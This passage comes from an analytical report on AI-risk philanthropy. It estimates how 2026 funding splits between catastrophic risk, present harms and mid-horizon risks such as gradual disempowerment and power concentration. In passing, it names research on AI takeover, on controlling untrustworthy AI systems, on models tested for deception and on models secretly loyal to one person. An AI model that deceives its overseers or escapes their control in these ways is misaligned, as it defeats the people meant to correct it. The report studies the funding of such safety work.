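Short terms alone can't explain a gap in the middle, however. They should make people care less about a harm the further away it is, so extinction would get the least attention, at least from people who expect it to be decades away. The demand for identifiable victims has the same weakness, because nobody has yet died in an AI takeover. Both could explain why presentists focus on present harms, but something else, such as ranking risks by their worst case, has to explain why futurists pass over the middle and focus on extinction. The account based on academic disciplines is unusual in explaining the focus of both groups.

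The tension Parson and colleagues described between early ignorance and late resistance is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the technology scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easiest to steer when its effects are least known. The ministry, for example, would have proof that it needed its experts only after they had left.

The University of Cambridge essay draws a hopeful lesson from the dilemma, suggesting that effects five to 15 years away may be a "sweet spot", close enough to present trends for people to prepare but not yet entrenched. Even if that is the best time to act, raising money might be hard because the evidence would consist of projections. The essay gives no evidence that entrenchment usually takes more than five years, and in the ministry it took three.

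### Who thinks the middle is neglected?

Several authors say that the middle gets too little attention, but their three papers amount to fewer than three independent observations because some build on others. Parson and colleagues described the gap in 2019. Prunkl and Whittlestone, citing Parson and colleagues, suggested in 2020 that the division into near-term and long-term may have led researchers to neglect effects in between. Baum also built on their work.

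The most recent version of this argument is in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The paper charts views of AI on two axes, how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and the time organisations need to change. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take the power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks. Defenders of existing professions and rules see the bottlenecks clearly but treat today's institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues find "a sparsity of thinking" that takes both seriously.

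They illustrate this with medicine. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon, and sceptics reply that clinical trials will still take years. The conversation often ends there, before anyone asks how regulators might make drug testing faster and more efficient. The ministry similarly needs to discuss how to reorganise checking, instead of whether to trust software or ban it.

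Kapoor and colleagues' chart has no time axis, so the missing quadrant isn't the same as the mid-horizon. The two overlap because slow organisational change would delay many of AI's effects, including harmful ones, until years after the technology arrived. They also call society's resilience the "most neglected" defence against AI risks, but give no figures. Their essay announces a new nonprofit that will work in this quadrant, which gives them a reason to describe it as sparse, though they acknowledge that other organisations already work there.

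Other authors see different gaps. Bailey and Schneider, in *The real long-term dangers of AI*, argue that the dispute between near-term and long-term camps distracts from harm to people's freedom to think. Researchers may still be studying a topic that the dispute leaves out, and people who claim there is a gap usually have a particular topic in mind. Most readers may not have heard of gradual disempowerment before CBS News covered it in October 2026, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, but national coverage has made the risk less obscure.

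Some sceptics would deny that there is a separate middle. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which considers the existential case unproven, counts job displacement and the concentration of power among harms that AI is already causing. If that is right, many mid-horizon risks are later stages of present problems, and presentists who fight those problems are already working on the mid-horizon risks too. Parson and colleagues conceded part of this in their first paper, noting that scholars already studied job losses, reputation scoring and autonomous weapons, all of which mattered in 2019 and could matter more later. The objection is weakest for lost expertise, since an institution can lose its ability to check software while the software still works well.

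### What the records should show

Good explanations for why mid-horizon risks might be neglected don't show that they are, because it is easy to come up with reasons for things that never happened. Most of these explanations, however, lead to predictions about grants, papers and rules that could turn out to be wrong.

| Explanation | What records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
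| Dead zone | Much work on current products and on human-level AI, little in between | Many mid-horizon projects that both camps fund or cite |
| Academic disciplines | Mid-horizon papers come mainly from mixed teams, or appear once data exist | Specialists working alone produce just as many, before there are data |
| Ranking by the worst case | Funders of extreme risks support slow risks mainly when applicants link them to extinction | The same funders often support slow risks without that link |
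| Identifiable victims | Money follows lawsuits and scandals | Money arrives before anyone has suffered |
| No event or responsible body | Safety rules cover single failures and name nobody to track slow change | Rules require someone to monitor effects over years |
| Short terms and grants | Funders that commit money for longer give mid-horizon risks a larger share | The length of grants makes no difference |
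| Collingridge dilemma | Spending rises only after institutions depend on the technology | Spending is highest while change is still cheap |

Anyone who checks these predictions has to classify projects by the harm they address and when it would occur. A search for the phrase "medium-term AI" would miss almost all the relevant work, including most of the research on courts, chatbots and lost skills. Whoever classifies the projects also has to decide in advance where power concentration belongs, since moving it, like moving AI takeover, could create or remove a gap.

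The predictions about timing may be the easiest to test, because grants and rules have dates. For example, the share of US federal court cases brought without lawyers jumped in the 2025 fiscal year. The idea that funders demand visible harm before they act would look like a good explanation if they began to pay for research on how courts could cope only after that jump, and a poor one if they began in 2023.

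## How is money divided between catastrophic risk and present harms?

Philanthropists expect to spend about $1.85 billion on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2026. Publicly traceable grants to address present harms total between $20 million and $155 million a year, depending on what is counted. Most explanations for why mid-horizon risks might be neglected predict a funding gap between these two categories, so we first need to know how large each one is and how reliable the figures are.

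Funders usually call work on catastrophic risk "AI safety", a label that also includes some research that would be useful whatever the danger turned out to be.

### Who pays for work on catastrophic risk

The most useful list of current spending is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects in public, and it compiles the bulletin mainly for people seeking grants. The 1 November edition covers 13 funders, and the totals below are sums of its figures.

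| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so an error in its row could matter more than errors in all the small rows.

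There are at least two figures for what Coefficient gave in 2025. Manifund added up the public grant lists for two funds and got $324.3 million for the AI fund and $85 million for the broader global catastrophic risks fund. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations), with biosecurity counted separately. That is more than the total on the AI fund's public list, so the list is incomplete.

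The lists are even less complete for 2026. In the autumn they showed $287 million so far, but Coefficient had committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund found that the lists omitted a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new AI alignment research organisation. Coefficient's total rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

The next two rows are much less certain. Manifund estimated $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, based partly on $130 million of "AI resilience" grants that the foundation was finalising in June. By November the foundation still hadn't published a list of those grants. The programme also covers AI's effects on young people, so some of the money may belong under present harms. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, gave its $200 million target in hiring material that it later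 took down, and an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* had put the figure at $350 million. Using $350 million for Longview would raise the 2026 total to about $2 billion. Using $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation instead of $250 million would lower the total to about $1.73 billion.

Some money appears twice in the total because funders give to one another. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety and makes small grants. But this can't change the total much. BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund, four of the smaller funders that pass on other donors' money, expect to give a combined $68 million, and removing all of it would cut the total by less than 4%.

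There are larger errors in both directions. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling on all its funding, including animal welfare. On the other hand, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient staff, says that the $1 billion comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation alone, and that dozens of other donors give additional money on Coefficient's advice. Manifund's table may include some of those donors, but probably not all.

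### Why other counts give different totals

Manifund also runs Trace, a database of past grants. When it launched in August 2026, it listed more than 4,500 AI safety grants going back to 2003, worth $2.8 billion in total, according to *Announcing Trace*. By November the total was $3.5 billion. Some of the extra $700 million must be new grants and some may be old ones that Manifund had only just found or estimated, but the totals don't show how much of each.

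Trace covers more than 20 years, so its total isn't comparable with the bulletin's annual figures. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the labels for each grant's purpose, and that they may be wrong. Where a funder publishes nothing, Trace contains a best guess. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, gives $25 million in 2026 according to Trace but $40 million according to the bulletin, which relies on private communications. Trace has individual records for only 9% of the money it attributes to that fund.

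Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and critic of the field, maps what she calls the "AI doom" ecosystem. Fortune (2025) reported that she had found hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI. By her count, a few donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk. They included Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

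Weiss-Blatt's figure and Trace's could both be right. Hers is older and covers existential risk and a few donors, while Trace's covers AI safety in general and more than 700 funders. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research to argue that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. The funding doesn't support his claim unless it changed people's minds, and campaigns about existential risk have had trouble holding the public's attention.

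A report by the Bull Moose Project gives a much larger number. According to a New York Post article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the report attributes $5.9 billion of spending, and another $37.8 billion of pledges, to a network of "doomers" centred on Coefficient. But Coefficient has given away only about $7 billion in its whole history, much of it to global health and farm animals (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), so the $5.9 billion probably includes a good deal of money that had nothing to do with AI.

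The Bull Moose Project also counts political donations, which grant databases mostly leave out. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported heavy spending before the midterm elections, so this omission matters more than it used to. A tally of grants can therefore understate what donors spend on AI safety, even if every grant is recorded correctly.

### Who pays for work on present harms

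Nobody seems to publish an equivalent of Manifund's bulletin for present harms. The largest visible effort is Humanity AI, a joint fund that ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar, announced in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years. Granted AI's *Humanity AI Forthcoming Open Call* reproduces the fund's first big announcement, made in May 2026, of more than $18 million in new money. Of this, $8 million was for a first group of organisations and $10 million was for an open call later in the year.

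The announcement names nine organisations that received $500,000 each. Sorted by theme, the money looks like this:

| Theme | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, accountability and research | AI Now Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology, Council on Foreign Relations, DAIR Institute, Partnership on AI, TechEquity | $3M |
| Public education and local decisions about AI | AI Civics, a programme based in libraries | $3M |
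| Journalism and culture | Pulitzer Center, Kinfolk Tech | $1M |
| Higher education | Student Defense | $0.5M |

Present harm is only an approximate label for these projects. The Council on Foreign Relations grant, for instance, pays for analysis of important AI issues in general. Humanity AI also lists protecting democratic institutions among its aims.

The European AI & Society Fund is smaller and more tightly focused. It distributed €2.4 million in 2025, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*. Coefficient's grant to Resolution was more than 50 times that amount. The projects the fund chose in 2025 included efforts to defend workers' rights, hold data centre operators responsible for environmental damage, and oppose AI-enabled profiling of black and migrant communities. The fund has since announced €10 million in pledges from 18 partners.

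It received 325 proposals for its accountability grants and funded 15, or about 5%. Small safety projects face similar odds. A $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, a new project at Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications, or about 6%. Low success rates show that many people want grants, but some of their projects may be weak, so the rates don't show which field has more good projects going unfunded.

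The OpenAI Foundation has given more than either of these funds. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, run arts and cultural programmes or produce local journalism. This follows a first fund of $50 million in 2025. It is public-interest money, but it mostly helps organisations explore what AI could do for them. Including it more than triples the visible total for present harms, but someone counting only work that prevents or remedies harm could reasonably leave most of it out.

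The large foundations' own grants are harder to find. Ford or MacArthur can pay for work on AI outside the joint fund, and a grant to a civil rights group may support a lawsuit about biased software without having "AI" in its title. About three-quarters of the applicants for the European fund's accountability grants were social justice organisations that don't work mainly on technology. If American grantees are similar, a search for "AI" in foundation databases would miss many of their grants.

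### Promised, approved and paid

Funders use "given" to mean that a donor has pledged money, a committee has recommended a grant, a foundation has signed an agreement, or a charity has received the payment, sometimes years later.

The OpenAI Foundation shows how much the amounts a funder announces, approves and pays out can differ. By late September 2026 it had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and approved more than $750 million, but had paid out a little under $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund. In December, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese article about the foundation's tax filing, put approvals over the previous eight months at $1 billion, with several hundred million paid. Much of this money has little to do with AI risk. For example, the foundation is spending $125 million on scientific data for medical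 research (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026).

Humanity AI has granted its money more slowly relative to its size, with $8 million, or 1.6% of its $500 million pledge, going to its first grantees. Comparing the full pledge with one year of safety grants would make the two sides look far closer than they are. But setting the $8 million against Coefficient's $1 billion would exaggerate the difference, because most of Humanity AI's money is still to come.

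The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants, which Tallinn and Moskovitz then pay for. Its main round for 2026 came to $63.13 million in 115 grants, after the total was revised down by about $1.4 million within two weeks of publication. In one case, the fund withdrew its recommendation after the recipient made public statements that the fund found objectionable. Such changes are small, but they show that the amount recommended can differ from the amount paid.

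Multi-year grants cause a larger distortion. Coefficient approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Together they add about $138 million to the commitments, but if the recipients spread the money evenly, they will spend only about $58 million a year. When commitments are rising quickly, the annual total is therefore much larger than the amount spent on work that year.

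There are also few people to give the money away. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct nearly all AI safety grants. Manifund could identify only three people on the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience team, whose programme it expects to give $250 million this year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to give out. Coefficient has some stake in this warning because it is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and is trying to hire grantmakers, but the OpenAI Foundation's payments also suggest that the money will go out slowly.

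### What governments and companies spend

Manifund leaves most government and company money out of its total. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million to which Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities also contribute. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the federal National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for a year of research on topics such as interpretability and control. In October the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years.

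OpenAI's own commitments vary widely in size. In November it promised $2 million for research on AI and children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). In September it had committed $1 billion to help operators of essential services defend against cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes this help as AI tools, training and technical support, so much of it may not be cash. It also doesn't clearly count as spending on either present harms or catastrophic risk, because AI-enabled attacks are happening now, but an attack that shut down power and water across a country could be a catastrophe.

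A large amount of other spending has no published total. AI companies pay their own staff to study alignment and test models for dangerous abilities. They also pay people to stop fraud and remove abusive material. Banks, employers and hospitals pay to check the software they buy.

Governments spend money on present harms without labelling it as AI spending. For example, a federal court is hearing Derek Mobley's case against Workday under ordinary discrimination law. Tallies of AI grants don't include the salaries of the judge, the police who investigate AI fraud or the officials who enforce privacy rules. None of them has a case to pursue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that paying for guardrails on fast-moving AI is a natural role for philanthropy because governments move more slowly. If so, donors will provide a larger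 share of spending on catastrophic risk than of spending on present harms, and comparing grants alone will exaggerate the difference between the two.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

A growing share of AI safety funding comes from companies whose products the recipients worry about. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140 billion in OpenAI shares and $27 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of those holdings.

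Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many of its employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring.

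The share of today's safety money that depends on such wealth varies with how dependence is defined. The OpenAI Foundation clearly depends on it. Macroscopic bought Anthropic shares in two early funding rounds, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, and Tallinn led the first of those rounds, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. These three funders account for about $384 million of the 2026 total, or a fifth. The share rises to about three-quarters if Coefficient and Moskovitz's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund are included, since Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. But he and his wife moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit last year so as not to profit from them, and his fortune came mainly from Facebook, so Coefficient could probably keep most of its programme going if Anthropic's shares collapsed.

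In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That overstates the present position but describes the expected growth well. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. This would be a modest increase for American charities as a whole, which received a record $617 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), but it could be enormous for AI safety. If 5% of the new money went to the field, it would match everything Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

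The money could also fail to arrive. If Anthropic's share price fell by a quarter, the founders' pledge would lose $28 billion, or about 15 years of safety grants at the 2026 rate. AI companies would also find it harder to raise money, which might slow the development of dangerous systems and so reduce the need for safety work. It would do less to reduce the needs of people whom existing software had already harmed. The main foundations supporting them, such as Ford and Mellon, have endowments that predate the AI boom, although a crash would still hurt the OpenAI Foundation's community grants.

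Donors with a stake in AI companies may also hesitate to fund those companies' critics. Coefficient has tried to reduce this problem for its newer investments. In October 2026 it announced that it would by default give any shares it acquires in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy grants wouldn't affect its own finances. Organisations that hope for donations from Anthropic's employees have no equally simple remedy.

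### How lopsided is the division?

The ratio depends mostly on what counts as spending on present harms. Each row in the table below changes or adds something to the row above it. For the European fund, the table uses 2025 grants, roughly $3 million, in place of 2026 grants.

| What counts as present-harm money | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI's announced grants and the European fund | $21M | $1,850M | 88 to 1 |
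| Adding OpenAI's community fund and child-safety research | $73M | $1,850M | 25 to 1 |
| Using a fifth of Humanity AI's pledge instead of its announced grants | $155M | $1,850M | 12 to 1 |
| Adding OpenAI's cyberdefence commitment | $1,155M | $1,850M | 1.6 to 1 |

Including one company's promise lowers the ratio from 12 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. But the last row isn't a fair comparison, because it counts company spending on one side and, on the other, omits what AI companies spend on their own safety research. The first row overstates the gap, because it compares money that safety funders expect to give with grants that Humanity AI had announced by May.

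The middle two rows are better estimates for philanthropy, though both leave out grants that foundations make on their own. Another $215 million a year in such grants would lower the ratio from 12:1 to 5:1, and American foundations might well be spending that much on AI-related rights, labour and education without labelling it as AI funding. Equal funding is much less likely, because it would require about $1.7 billion a year in uncounted grants, or 17 times Humanity AI's average annual pledge.

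Donors probably give between five and 25 times as much to reduce catastrophic risks as to address present harms. So Loi and colleagues were right that the long-term view attracts far more of this money, although whether its share is "outsized" depends on how much harm each kind of risk would cause. When government and company spending is included, nobody has the figures to tell which side gets more.

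The imbalance doesn't show that safety work took funding from work on present harms. None of Humanity AI's ten founding partners appears among Manifund's 13 funders, and Coefficient's rise from $168 million to more than $1 billion came mainly from a couple who were already its principal donors. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest exception, since it funds both kinds of work and could move money between them.

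## How much money is aimed at risks in the middle?

In 2026, funders are putting roughly $1 million to $10 million into mid-horizon risks on a strict definition, and $4 million to $37 million on a broad one. AI safety philanthropy totals about $1.85 billion, so even the top of the broad range is 2% of it. The mid-horizon figures cover programmes with a stated interest in such risks and grantees that clearly work on them. The largest funders may also pay for such work without labelling it, and that spending could change the estimates more than any of the programmes below.

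### The counting rule

The strict count includes grants mainly about people gradually delegating decisions to AI or about AI weakening institutions. A study of whether caseworkers could still assess disability claims without software would qualify. The broad count adds grants on power concentration (a small group gaining extreme control over everyone else), democracy, and society's resilience to AI's effects. Both counts exclude alignment research, work on AI takeover, tests for dangerous abilities, general AI policy, and defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

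Leaving out cyber and disease defences makes a large difference to the broad share. The OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million this year through a programme called "AI resilience", but Manifund lists the programme's priorities as biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's impact on young people. Counting it because of its name would raise the broad share to about 15%.

The count includes one year's worth of each multi-year grant. If a programme covers several subjects and gives no breakdown, each subject gets an equal share of its money in the count, though the real split is probably different in every case.

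### Two calls on power concentration

In 2024, the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million through its programme *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. It expected to give each project $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and later chose 13 projects. Spread over three years, that is at most $1.3 million a year.

The institute gave "rampant decision automation" as one of its reasons for the call, which is close to the welfare ministry's problem, but most of the projects are about other things. Two of the nine projects whose summaries describe the work meet the strict rule. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, is simulating online debate before elections to test defences against manipulation. Another team is building an index of how AI helps governments, including those of mature democracies, become more authoritarian.

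Six more of the nine belong only in the broad count. They include newspaper investigations into AI companies' lobbying, a review of surveillance laws, and a system that would let publishers control how AI companies use their data. The remaining project will commission research on safeguards that people can't easily remove from freely downloadable models. That could help spread power by making such models safer to release, but the research is ordinary technical safety work. None of the nine examines whether officials can still check the software they use.

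By November 2026 the institute had no open call on the subject. According to Manifund, the institute's only open programme paid people to make online content about AI risks.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) could involve much more money. It closed to applicants on 2 July, and typical grants run from $100,000 to $2 million a year. Longview thinks hard-to-reverse steps towards extreme power concentration could plausibly happen within five years, which puts them inside the mid-horizon window. Like Kulveit and colleagues, it describes a route in which a government automates the jobs of soldiers and clerks and so no longer needs their cooperation.

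Three of Longview's 12 priority areas fit the strict count fairly well:

- **Oversight of AI in government.** Possible projects include keeping AI agents' logs as official records and strengthening watchdogs such as inspectors general.
- **Political economy.** This covers falling wages, and governments that come to depend on income from AI rather than on their citizens.
- **Tools for citizens.** Longview would like AI that helps voters, journalists and legislative staff to understand events and deliberate.

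The other areas, such as detecting models that are secretly loyal to one person, belong only in the broad count.

The welfare ministry would still be an awkward applicant. Longview wants proposals to focus tightly on extreme power concentration, to assume that AI will advance well beyond its mid-2026 abilities, and to produce something useful within months. A three-year study of caseworkers' skills would involve existing software and no attempt to seize power. Longview says it is open to long projects, so the study's length might not rule it out, but its subject probably would.

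Longview's call is the largest and least certain item. If Longview makes one grant in each area at its typical rates, the call will add $1.2 million to $24 million a year to the broad count and $0.3 million to $6 million to the strict one.

### Programmes on delegation and slow change

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, has come closest to addressing the ministry's problem. The "Human Empowerment" strand of its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* is about when people should keep control of a decision. They might keep it because it improves the result, because someone must be responsible for the decision even if the result is slightly worse, or because they couldn't take control back later. In other cases, Foresight thinks, insisting on human control may waste the benefits of AI. It suggests a project to "detect and fix hollow oversight", which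 is what the office with the 36-second reviews needed.

Very little money is involved. Grants typically run from $30,000 to $100,000, and Foresight makes smaller grants in this strand than in most of the others. It closed applications on 31 October and expects to review them in about three months, so the call adds nothing to the 2026 total. Ten grants of $30,000 would add $300,000 in 2027.

Foresight also judges applications by how much they would reduce existential risk and whether they can make real progress before human-level AI arrives. The first criterion fits the earlier explanation that funders rank risks by their worst case.

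Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September with a longer-term pledge of €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Manifund estimates that the fund will give around $10 million in 2026. Its six subjects include power concentration and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. If the fund split that money evenly among the six, $1.7 million would fall in the strict count and $3.3 million in the broad one.

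Both figures are generous, because the fund opened with less than four months of the year left, and slow effects on how people grow up and behave aren't quite the same as weakened institutions. The foundation behind the fund has also supported groups such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The low estimates therefore count nothing for the fund.

In August EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund supports technical safety and AI governance, including "post-AGI governance", or how to govern a society in which AI can do most work at least as well as people. That might cover gradual disempowerment, but also much that would happen after 2034. Manifund expects the fund to give $4 million this year, but found no public record of its grants as of 1 November. In the high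 estimates, a tenth of that $4 million, or $0.4 million, goes to mid-horizon risks.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to start new AI safety organisations to address "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The ministry's trouble fits that description, but Coefficient automatically screens out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a founder would have to present that trouble as part of a larger disaster.

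Tailwind adds nothing to the 2026 count because it opened in September and listing an initiative doesn't mean funding it. It could matter a great deal later, since its second-stage grants range from $2 million to $20 million. One $20 million grant for work on hollow oversight would be twice the highest strict estimate for the whole year.

### What the Freedom Track buys

The Survival and Flourishing Fund seems at first to contradict these small numbers. In 2024 it created a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track for grants, according to its *S-Process Tracks*. The Freedom Track seeks work on privacy, free speech and the danger that AI will concentrate authority. The Fairness Track covers monopolies, discrimination and who benefits from AI. Each had an estimated budget of $2 million to $4 million for 2026. According to Manifund, the Freedom Track came to $31.22 million and the Fairness Track to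 $8.02 million, together 62% of the main round.

A track's total shows who recommended the grants, though, not what the grants are for. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar given to an applicant would do. The funders make similar estimates about the recommenders, and these determine how much of the budget each recommender controls. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend their money wherever they estimate the next dollar would do the most good. Freedom Track recommenders can choose any eligible applicant, so a large Freedom total may mean only that the funders trusted those recommenders with a lot of money.

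The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that a track's name may not describe what its recommenders fund. Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million that year, but applications aimed at freedom alone received only $1.11 million from all recommenders combined. Another $10.71 million went to applications that claimed to serve both freedom and fairness. The fund said recommenders had crossed track boundaries so often that the tracks had become "less meaningful".

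The Freedom Track's largest recommendation was $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, best known for its warnings that misaligned AI will kill everyone. The next largest were about $1 million for PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, $749,000 for a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation, and $689,000 for the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which employs Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

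ACS received $706,000 across all tracks, the round's clearest example of money that belongs in the strict count. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because the grant is for general support, which ACS can spend on its other research, and because $306,000 of it was a matching pledge that depended on outside donations. The Fairness Track gave ACS nothing, although Kasirzadeh, who developed the accumulative hypothesis, was one of the track's three recommenders. The track directed only $1.8 million in total, so the lack of a grant may not reflect anyone's opinion of the subject.

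Sorting the 2025 grantees by their main work gives the following list.

| Grantee | Recommended in 2025 | Included in |
|---|---|---|
| ACS | $706,000 | Strict |
| Forethought Research | $103,000 | Strict, high estimate only |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $565,000 | Broad |
| Center for Humane Technology | $468,000 | Broad |
| Effective Institutions Project | $378,000 | Broad |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | Broad |
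| Meaning Alignment Institute | $149,000 | Broad |
| Plurality Institute | $100,000 | Broad |
| Odyssean Institute | $79,000 | Broad |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | Broad, high estimate only |
| Civic AI Security Program | $600,000 | Broad, high estimate only |
| OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers | $251,000 | Broad, high estimate only |

Forethought is a borderline case because it studies many consequences of very advanced AI, including seizures of power. The last three groups are also borderline because they serve many other purposes, although journalists, whistleblowers and an informed public help keep powerful organisations in check, and the Future of Life Institute counted journalism as work against power concentration.

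On this classification, work on mid-horizon risks received at most 2.4% of the 2025 round by the strict count and 8% to 13% by the broad count. Classifying the tracks by name would have put the figure at 46%.

The 2026 estimates extrapolate from these results. The low estimates assume that the same groups received the same amounts as in 2025, with only ACS in the strict count. The high estimates assume that the groups kept their share of a round nearly twice as large. This gives $0.7 million to $1.5 million for the strict count and $2.7 million to $8 million for the broad one, compared with $39 million when going by the tracks' names.

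The projection is wrong if the funders or recommenders changed their priorities in 2026, but there is some reason to expect continuity. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson served on the Freedom Track in 2025 and, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), in 2024. Mowshowitz was a recommender again in 2026.

The process may also put unfamiliar subjects at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications and that recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on it. That allows at most nine minutes per application, with no time for discussion. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours and still felt short of time. In nine minutes, a recommender can probably judge a well-known alignment group more confidently than they can judge a newcomer who wants to study welfare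 offices.

### The strict and broad totals

The count should also include a $200,000 grant to Forethought in February 2026, recorded in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Manifund gives a number of experts their own budgets to distribute. The grant was the largest in its funding cycle and about a tenth of the money distributed in that cycle.

| Programme | Strict, 2026 | Broad, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
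| Longview's call | $0.3M–$6.0M | $1.2M–$24.0M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $0.7M–$1.5M | $2.7M–$8.0M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | $0–$1.7M | $0–$3.3M |
| Future of Life Institute's call | $0–$0.3M | $0.3M–$1.2M |
| Transformative AI Fund | $0–$0.4M | $0–$0.4M |
| Manifund's grant to Forethought | $0–$0.2M | $0.2M |
| Foresight's call and Project Tailwind | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $1.0M–$10.1M | $4.4M–$37.1M |
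| Share of $1,850M | 0.05%–0.5% | 0.2%–2.0% |

The broad count is about four times the strict one, and Longview accounts for most of the gap at the high end. Longview regards extreme power concentration as a catastrophe in its own right, one that could last for generations. A reader who agrees could reasonably classify its call as funding for catastrophic risks, as with AI takeover. That would lower the broad count to $3–13 million and the strict count to $1–4 million.

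### Is the money growing?

The number of programmes is certainly growing. Of those above, only the Future of Life Institute's call and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks date from 2024. The calls from Longview and Foresight, the GTR and Transformative AI funds, and Project Tailwind all came in 2026.

The dollar amount has probably risen too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round was worth about $20 million. If 8% to 13% of that round belongs in the broad count, as in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's call was worth up to $1.2 million a year, the 2024 total was between $2 million and $4 million. The broad range for 2026 starts just above that range and goes much higher.

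Mid-horizon work's share of AI safety money may not have risen. Coefficient's spending grew roughly sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the rest of the field had grown as fast, mid-horizon funding would have needed to reach between $11 million and $23 million to keep its share, and the estimated range for 2026 is too wide to tell whether it did.

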